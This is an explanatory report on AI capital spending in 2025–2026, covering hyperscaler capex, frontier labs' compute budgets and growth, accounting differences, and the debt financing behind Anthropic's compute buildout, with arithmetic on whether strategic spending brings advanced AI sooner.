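# AI capital spending, and whether treating frontier AI as strategic brings it sooner

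## What is being bought, and what it would mean to bring AI forward

AI capital expenditure, or AI capex, is the money companies spend on long-lived assets for AI: chips, the buildings that house them, and the machinery that powers and cools them. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the American companies that own the largest data centres. These are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Their AI capex is heading for nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

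Customers pay for AI, which is reason enough to build a good deal of this. Some executives and governments give a further reason. They describe frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, as a technology that will give whoever gets it first a decisive and lasting advantage. To spend or govern on that view is to treat frontier AI as strategic. Strategic treatment could bring advanced AI sooner through a chain of five links:

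1. A company or government believes that being first to advanced AI would be decisive.
2. Because of that belief, it spends more money than it would have spent anyway.
3. The extra money becomes working compute. Compute is the computing work that AI needs, and a chip supplies it only once it sits in a finished building with power.
4. The extra compute produces more capable models.
5. AI reaches some named level of capability at an earlier date.

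### Where the chain can break

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers an example of the belief. In October 2026 it published an S-1, the prospectus a company files with the American market regulator before first selling shares to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and took Anthropic to be claiming that it would lose to its rivals without such AI. That is one commentator's reading, and a company may also fear losing to rivals for ordinary commercial reasons.

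A company that holds the belief still has to find the money. Keeping compute growing at its recent pace takes exponentially more capital, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that a company that buys capacity for tenfold yearly growth and gets fivefold goes bankrupt, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

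Companies can also spend money without gaining much compute. Part of the hyperscalers' capex pays for future capacity and for maintaining existing systems, according to Axios. Price also affects how much compute the money buys. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of capacity it had secured at short notice, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts.

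Training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But labs with little compute can make up part of the gap by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Even a better model may not bring the date forward if the improvement is in abilities that the named level does not depend on.

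The later links can also hold when the belief plays no part. Demand for tokens, the small units of text or code that a model reads and writes, appears to be growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold, according to an informal estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A chip adds the same computing capacity whether a cloud company buys it to meet that demand or for fear of a rival. So the spending boom could bring capable AI sooner even if nobody held the strategic view.

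### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Each multiplication or addition is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Nvidia's H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in a number format common in training. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two.

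A data centre holds thousands of these chips in racks of servers, along with networking, cooling and power supply. Builders usually give its size in electric power. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Nearly all the money is therefore spent before the chips are in use, and the owner has little reason to leave them idle. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts available at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

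Developers make a model by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. They feed it text and other data, adjusting the values after each batch to improve its predictions. A later stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. This often involves reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and its values are adjusted to make the successful approaches more likely. A training run is one pass through this process, and the largest runs use many chips for months. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

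Inference is the use of a finished model, as when somebody types a question and the chips compute an answer. Each answer costs little, but the total cost rises with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

### How a lab divides its compute

A frontier lab, meaning a company or division that trains the most capable models, also needs compute for experiments. Before a big run, it tests ideas at small and medium scale, generates synthetic data, and trains models it never releases. Training compute and experiment compute together make up R&D compute.

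Experiments take far more compute than outsiders tend to assume. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and nearly $2 billion on inference in 2024, based on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. The final training runs for its released models cost only about a tenth of the R&D sum. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same estimate for two Chinese companies newly listed in Hong Kong, and found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, and drops to about 12% without it. These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between jobs and after crashes, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation done.

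The split between R&D and inference varies much more. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, a ratio of about twenty to one, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's ratio for the whole of 2025 was about three to two, based on second-hand reports. Anthropic has since given better numbers in its IPO filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude.

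Anthropic runs all this capacity as one pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). A chip that serves customers in the afternoon can, in principle, run experiments at night. But when a cloud company hosts a lab's model for its own customers, the lab may not control those chips or be able to move them to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

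### Three quantities that people confuse

Cloud companies' capex is the money they spend on equipment, which they record when they buy it. A lab's yearly compute bill is mostly rent, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The compute of one training run is the amount of arithmetic it uses, measured in FLOP and often restated as a dollar cost.

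One chip can appear in all three. Suppose a cloud company spends $40,000 (an assumed round number) on an H100, including its share of the server, building and power equipment. It rents the chip to a lab at $2 an hour, about the usual market rate in Epoch AI's estimates for 2024, so the lab pays $17,520 for a year of 8,760 hours. In the first year, the lab uses the chip for a training run lasting 100 days, or 2,400 hours.

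| Where the chip appears | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's capex | $40,000 | $0 |
| Lab's yearly compute bill | $17,520 | $17,520 |
| Part of that bill that belongs to the training run | $4,800 | $0 |

Adding the capex to the lab's bill would count the chip twice, because the cloud company earns back its $40,000 through the rent. Capex can also jump in a year when labs' bills barely change, and those bills can keep rising after capex levels off.

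To get from dollars to FLOP, or back, Denain and Wu use this relation:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, which they take to be 15% to 35% for the main part of training. At 25%, the chip in the example does about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in its 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would need about 4,700 such chips over the same 100 days and cost about $22 million in rent. For GPT-4.5, multiplying the estimates for chips, days and price gives a cost from about $130 million, using the low end of each, to about $1.2 billion, using the high end.

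A lab that owns its chips pays no rent, so for its longer historical series Epoch AI counted only the share of the cluster's cost that falls within the training period. If the chip in the example lasts five years, the run's hardware cost under this method is about $2,200 before electricity. That is less than half the rental figure, so two honest estimates of a model's cost can differ widely.

Real accounts show this double entry. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own models, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year, Epoch AI reported. The chips were already in xAI's accounts as capex, and they now appear in Anthropic's as a bill. By October the contracts with SpaceXAI, as the merged company calls itself, had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware.

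A company's yearly compute spending and the size of its training runs can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, the final run for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Headlines also use a fourth number, the amount a lab has promised to pay in future, which is larger than the others and easy to misuse. Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure were $895.4 billion in early November 2026, with about $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. CNN Chile reported that Anthropic's actual compute costs for January to September were $18.8 billion.

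### Two ways to bring a date forward

A timeline is the expected date at which AI reaches a specified level of capability, such as finishing half of a given set of week-long software projects unaided. Compressing a timeline means bringing that date forward. More compute can do this in two ways that behave differently.

A one-off jump raises the amount of compute once without changing its growth rate, while faster growth multiplies compute by a larger factor every year. If the named level needs K times today's compute, methods stay as they are, and compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is ln K ÷ ln g years. A jump by a factor J shortens the wait by ln J ÷ ln g years, however far away the level is. Faster growth shortens the wait by a fixed percentage, so it saves little time if the level is near and a lot if it is distant. The table compares doubling compute today with raising growth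 from threefold to fourfold a year.

| Compute needed, relative to today | Wait at 3× a year | Time saved by doubling compute once | Time saved by growing 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1 year | 7.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 27× | 3 years | 7.6 months | 7.5 months |
| 729× | 6 years | 7.6 months | 14.9 months |

The growth rates are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. But it is unrealistic to assume that methods stay fixed. Better methods give the same capability for less compute, and this algorithmic progress shortens every wait in the table.

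Many of the quickest ways to get more compute are one-time jumps. A lab can rent chips that others were using, as Anthropic did in Memphis, or move its own chips from customers to research. Both are limited. If Anthropic had spent its entire compute budget for the first half of 2026 on R&D and internal use, it would have raised compute for those uses by half at most, with none left for customers. Taking share from the rest of the industry is limited too. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the world's total triples. After five years they hold about 80%, leaving almost no share to gain. Going from 20% to 100% would be a one-time fivefold gain, equal to about a year and a half of threefold annual growth.

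Beyond that point a lab's compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require more than doubling capex every year, even after allowing for better chips, and Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. The gain from buying early can also be temporary. A company that spends next year's budget this year gets ahead of its original path, but if it then buys less, it returns to that path and reaches later levels no sooner.

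"Sooner" means sooner than under some alternative, and the choice of alternative can determine the answer. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year with strategic spending included, and a given level of AI needs 27 times today's compute. If compute would otherwise have stayed flat and methods had not improved, that level would never have been reached. If ordinary commerce would have tripled compute every year, the level arrives seven and a half months sooner with strategic spending. If commerce alone would have delivered growth of 3.8 times a year, the gain shrinks to about one month. The relevant comparison for strategic treatment is with commercial growth alone, which is unlikely to be slow, since customers are asking for more compute than Anthropic can supply. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, so anyone who claims that the strategic view has brought AI forward has to estimate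 how much companies would have built without it.

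## How much is being spent, and how fast it grows

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent a little over $210 billion on long-lived assets between July and September 2026. That was 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025 and 22% more than in the previous three months, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a scoreboard of the companies' quarterly results. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, a record for all but Microsoft.

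### The series since 2023

Spending in that one quarter equaled 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Epoch AI's series covers a longer period and adds Oracle. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the quarterly figures from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the end of 2025, and found that spending grew 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the 2025 total at nearly half a trillion dollars and projects $770 billion for 2026 if that growth continues.

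Dividing $770 billion by 1.72 for each year back gives rough totals for earlier years. These assume a constant growth rate, so actual spending will have differed somewhat. In the table below, the figures for Q3 2025 and the first two quarters of 2026 follow from Fitzgerald's growth rates and his total of $515 billion for the year to September.

| Period | Fitzgerald, four firms | Epoch AI, five firms with Oracle |
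|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | about $150 billion (trend) |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | about $260 billion (trend) |
| 2025 | – | about $450 billion (trend) |
| Q3 2025 | about $114 billion | – |
| Q1 2026 | about $133 billion | – |
| Q2 2026 | about $172 billion | – |
| Q3 2026 | $210 billion | – |
| Full year 2026 | $720–740 billion (company guidance) | $770 billion (trend) |

Growth has picked up in 2026. An 84% rise over twelve months is above the top of Epoch AI's interval.

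### Why counts of the same quarter differ

The Financial Times counted $207 billion for the same four companies in the same quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Nearly all of the $3 billion gap between this total and Fitzgerald's comes from Amazon, which is at $75.8 billion in the Financial Times count and $78.7 billion in Fitzgerald's, which includes finance leases.

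A finance lease gives a company the use of an asset for most of the asset's life, and accountants treat it much like a purchase on credit. Suppose a cloud company takes a ten-year finance lease on $10 billion of equipment. A count of cash purchases would leave the lease out. Epoch AI's count would add the whole $10 billion in the quarter when the lease begins. Meta's definition of capex would add only the part of each payment that reduces the debt, on average $1 billion a year. All three methods are defensible. The first and third track money leaving the company, while Epoch AI's is closer to the capacity the company has gained.

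Companies also count spending at different times. Microsoft includes equipment it has received but not yet paid for (accrual accounting), while Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments. When orders are growing fast, deliveries run ahead of payments, so the accrual figure is higher.

*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) puts purchases of property and equipment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 93% from $257.4 billion. Fitzgerald's total for the same months is at least $18 billion higher. Both counts give $132 billion for Alphabet, and their figures for Meta differ by less than $3 billion, so the rest of the gap comes from Amazon and Microsoft.

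The total also depends on which companies are counted. Oracle expects to spend $92.5 billion in its financial year to May 2027, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Including that spending, about $23 billion a quarter, would raise the third-quarter total to about $230 billion. MTN Consulting, which tracks a larger set of companies, counted over $500 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's measure excludes operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting, so even that measure understates what the hyperscalers have invested in capacity.

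### Guidance for 2026

Guidance is what a company tells investors it expects to spend. The four companies have given guidance for 2026, and Fitzgerald's comparison shows how it changed through the year.

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
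| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total is only a rough guide because Amazon's figure counts cash spending, while Microsoft's and Meta's include finance leases (*Hyperscaler Capex Guidance Passes $700B for 2026*, 2026).

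Changes in spending guidance can reflect prices or supply delays rather than demand for computers. When Amazon raised its guidance in July, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed the higher cost of memory chips. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

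Amazon had spent $175.7 billion by the end of September. Its full-year figure leaves about $44 billion for the fourth quarter, far less than it spent in the third, so either it is about to slow down sharply or it will spend more than it has told investors. To reach even the bottom of their ranges, Alphabet and Meta, by contrast, would need to spend about $63 billion and $49 billion in the fourth quarter, well above the records they set in the third.

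### What companies and analysts expect for 2027

None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its data centres in Memphis, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, after $88.1 billion in 2026. That would be more than three times its 2026 spending, and more than any of the four expects to spend this year.

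The other numbers for 2027 are outsiders' forecasts:

- Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely for the four companies, unless the AI industry deliberately slows down.
- Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes as high as $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).
- TrendForce, a market-research firm, forecasts over $1.5 trillion for nine companies, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that this would be a 60% rise on $957 billion in 2026, and that TrendForce had earlier forecast 50%.

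All of these figures imply slower growth than in 2026. Fitzgerald's $1 trillion would raise the four companies' spending by about 37%, while another year of growth at Epoch AI's 72% rate would take it to about $1.26 trillion.

Forecasts of a slowdown have a poor record so far. In July 2026 FactSet (2026), a financial data company, reported analysts' estimates of over $690 billion for 2026 and over $900 billion by 2028, and noted that analysts had repeatedly raised them. Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027 is already well above the 2028 figure. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI wrote that company statements and analysts' forecasts implied less spending than the $770 billion its trend projected. The October guidance exceeds $800 billion when it includes Oracle's $92.5 billion, although part of Oracle's year falls in 2027. The companies may find it harder to beat the forecasts again, since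 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

### How much of the money is for AI

Epoch AI notes that no company publishes the AI share of its capex, though executives consistently attribute the growth to AI. Alphabet comes closest, saying that the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments, and that about 65% of that went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres.

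Amazon's spending puts an upper limit on AI's share, because the company also buys warehouses and delivery equipment. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the quarter. (Fitzgerald gives the AWS share as over 73%, but his own figures work out at 65%.) If every dollar at AWS and the other three companies went to AI, and none of Amazon's other spending did, AI would make up about 87% of the four companies' capex, or roughly $630–640 billion of their 2026 guidance. The true share must be lower, because AWS, Microsoft and Alphabet also buy ordinary servers and storage for cloud customers. Axios's figure of nearly $700 billion in AI capex fits under this limit only if it includes Oracle.

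Buckley's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated* reports an older estimate, from the market-research firm Dell'Oro, that the four largest American cloud companies spent over $340 billion on data centres in 2025. That is about three-quarters of Epoch AI's total for five companies, and data centres also do work unrelated to AI. It is still safe to say that most of the spending is on AI, but any more exact share would be a guess.

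AI capex also covers more than frontier AI. Meta uses its chips both to train models and to choose the posts and adverts people see on Instagram, and outside estimates put the split at roughly half and half in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. A rise in capex is therefore a weaker guide to the compute available to frontier labs than it appears.

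### Four growth rates

Spending and compute are growing at different rates, and frontier labs are growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives the labs' spending rates as of November 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the rate for chips.

| What is growing | Growth a year | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of five hyperscalers | 1.7× | dollars |
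| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | dollars |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | dollars |
| New AI chip capacity worldwide | 2.5× | H100-equivalents sold each quarter |

The hyperscaler and chip rates are more consistent than they seem. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 1.7 times the money buys about 2.2 times the compute. Epoch AI allows a range of two to three times, which includes the measured 2.5. OpenAI's numbers are also consistent. Tripling spending at 30% better value buys 3.9 times the compute, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, a seventeenfold rise in two years.

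Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from a small base of $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That quarter's spending exceeded the total for the first half of the year, which Tom's Hardware puts at $8.95 billion, 3.8 times the figure for the first half of 2025. But Anthropic bought a good part of its third-quarter capacity at short notice and at a high price. Hourly GPU rental prices had also risen by about 30% across the industry by May 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. So Anthropic's compute has probably grown by less in 2026 than its past spending rate would suggest.

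New chip capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is higher because it includes the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further more recently, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its newest chips, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. A single supplier can also change the growth rate quickly. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

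All these figures use peak operations per second, which is a poor guide to performance on some kinds of work. An AI agent working through a long task in many steps can be limited more by the speed of a chip's memory and of the links between chips than by arithmetic speed. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for these limits and found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold. The supply of useful AI work may therefore be growing considerably faster than the compute figures suggest, at least for serving customers.

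### Why the leading labs outgrow the world

A company can grow faster than its industry for as long as it can keep increasing its share. OpenAI and Anthropic had room to do that because most of the world's AI chips were being used for other things. Epoch AI's middle estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for xAI, or about 6.1 million in total.

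The world total is less certain, because chips take time to install after a sale. Sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the five labs had 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the labs had about half. By the same calculation, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% to 24%, slightly above Epoch AI's estimate of 15% to 20%. The estimates for individual labs are also uncertain. DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

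The remaining chips ranked posts and adverts, ran freely downloadable models, worked on images, audio and biology, or served smaller AI companies. The two labs can outbid many of those users because their sales are growing so fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Both labs have also signed up for more compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity would be growing 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power even faster, since newer chips do more computation per watt.

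When a lab rents chips that used to rank adverts, compute for frontier AI grows but world capex stays the same. World totals alone would therefore have understated how fast compute for frontier AI was growing in 2024 and 2025. They will also understate the slowdown when labs have few chips left to take over from other uses.

### When the share runs out

In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs grow fourfold a year while the world grows threefold. Their share therefore rises by a third each year, from 20% to 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and then 84% in the fifth year, and would reach 100% after about five and a half years.

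The threefold rate for the world may be too high, because it describes the stock of chips in 2025, when the 2023 surge in sales was still pushing the total up. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow to that rate, and the labs' share will reach its limit much sooner. The dates below assume the labs had 20% of the stock at the end of 2025.

| World compute grows | Two labs reach 50% | Two labs reach 100% |
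|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.2 years (early 2029) | 5.6 years (mid-2031) |
| 2.5× a year | 1.9 years (end of 2027) | 3.4 years (mid-2029) |

The 50% column is the more realistic limit because Google and Meta have their own labs and chips, and Chinese companies are not going to hand theirs over. Epoch AI points out that the room for growth runs out even sooner if compute is spread over four or five leading labs instead of two.

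Epoch AI estimates that fourfold annual growth in capacity after that would require capex to more than double each year, and the factor may be nearer three. If chips improve by 30% a year, capex would have to rise about 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). Since 2024, 1.7-fold growth in capex has come with 2.5-fold growth in capacity, and at that ratio capex would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capex in 2027. At 2.7- to 3.1-fold growth a year, that would become $7–10 trillion by 2029, in a world economy of a little over $100 trillion. Even TrendForce's forecast has capex growing only 1.6-fold in 2027.

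If capex keeps rising 1.7-fold a year and the labs' share of compute stays constant, their compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, the same as everyone else's. A level of AI that needs 27 times today's compute with current methods would then be 3.6 years away, instead of 2.4 if the labs' share kept growing. Better methods could make up for the delay.

Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop suddenly at that point, and the arithmetic supports this. If capex stopped growing after several years in which new capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, companies would still add chips every year, and each year's chips would provide 30% more compute per dollar than the previous year's. Ignoring chips that wear out, the world's stock of compute would grow by about 80% in the first year of flat spending, 57% in the second and 47% in the third. If the labs' share stayed the same, their compute would grow at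 those rates too, far below fourfold a year.

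## Where the money comes from, and what could stop it

Until 2026 the hyperscalers as a group could pay for capex out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests anything. Epoch AI fitted the same kind of growth curve to operating cash flow and cash capex for the four biggest spenders and Oracle, using data up to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew about 23% a year and cash capex about 70%. If those trends continued, capex would catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving no free cash flow (operating cash flow minus cash capex). Changing the start date of the fit moved that date by one quarter either way.

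### The third-quarter results

As projected, the five companies spent more than they took in. They spent $230 billion between July and September and took in $199 billion, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026), which cites the research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A year earlier, they took in $61 billion more than they spent. The dates in the table are from Epoch AI, and four of the cash flow figures are from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. The Oracle figure is the five-company total minus those four.

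| Company | When free cash flow would turn negative, on trend | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already had | about −$6 billion |
| Amazon | mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow turned negative earlier than their trends implied, partly because of one-off costs. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. Meta booked $9.9 billion of legal costs, and paying just a quarter of them in cash would account for its whole shortfall. One-off costs are a less likely explanation over a longer period. Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026) reports that the five companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow by $14 billion over the first nine months of 2026, the first such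 gap in a Reuters series that starts in 2011.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Amazon earned $20.7 billion in the same quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). A company spends the cash when it buys a server, but accountants spread the cost over the server's working life as depreciation. Much of that cost has yet to reduce reported profits. Meta alone had $89.5 billion of unfinished assets, mostly data centres, that will add to depreciation once they are in use.

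The companies first freed cash by paying shareholders less. Globes reports that their share buybacks fell 83%, and that dividends and buybacks together fell from 27.4% of operating cash flow to 9.3%. The remaining payouts came to about $50 billion over nine months, so cutting them too would not free much more.

Outside investors now supply the difference:

- Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *Amazon Craters As Cash Burn Explodes, Weak Guide* (2026), a repost from the market blog ZeroHedge.
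- Meta announced plans to sell up to $97.5 billion of shares. Its chip suppliers Nvidia and AMD agreed to buy $4 billion of them, Globes reports.
- Google announced in June that it would raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).
- Across the industry, companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds by mid-October, around 90% more than in all of 2025, CryptoPotato reports.

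If Epoch AI's two growth rates held for another year, the five companies would spend $391 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2027 and take in $245 billion, so they would have to find the other $146 billion elsewhere. If capex growth halved to 35%, they would still have to find about $66 billion.

### One deal, step by step

Frontier labs have no large, steady business to borrow against. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for that plan, of which $34.5 billion pays for chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres. The chip deal works like this:

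1. Anthropic commits to a five-year lease on more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction (a special-purpose vehicle), borrows the money. The lenders include Blackstone, global banks and funds that Apollo manages.
3. The lenders release the cash in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never runs far ahead of the equipment that secures it.
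4. The vehicle buys the racks and rents them to Anthropic, whose rent covers the interest and repays the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the TPU maker Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale it makes up what most of the lenders are still missing, up to a reported $29 billion.

The debt comes in three tranches, or layers, with different rights.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Place in the queue |
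|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes | ahead of B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | ahead of B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | last |

At an assumed average rate of 6%, repaying $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years takes about $8.2 billion a year.

Five data centre sites totalling 1.43 gigawatts follow the same pattern. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% through its project companies to construct the buildings. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them for ten years, and Anthropic will pay Fluidstack. If Fluidstack doesn't pay its rent, Google can either pay the rent and take over the lease or pay a sum towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Google's support for each lease begins only when that lease does, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to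 finish the buildings.

Analysts call this vendor-supported finance. Broadcom and Google provide a promise rather than cash, and they benefit because more TPU systems go into use.

### What the 8.5% tranche shows

The B lenders have no promise from Broadcom and are repaid last. They lent $4.5 billion anyway, which is good evidence that some large investors trusted Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the racks. Their interest rate also gives a rough measure of the risk they saw. If they could otherwise have earned the A2 rate, the extra 2.75 points a year would make up for a 2.5% yearly chance of default if they then lost everything, or 4.7% if they recovered half. Over five years, that is a 12% to 21% chance of default. Lenders usually want more interest than they need to cover expected losses, so their own estimates were probably lower.

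The tranche is only 13% of the debt, so it does not show that Anthropic could have borrowed the whole sum alone. Broadcom's promise saved relatively little interest, since paying 8.5% on the A2 tranche would have cost only $660 million a year more. The promise mattered mainly because it earned most of the debt an investment-grade rating, meaning that rating agencies think default unlikely. Insurers and pension funds are major buyers of such debt, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

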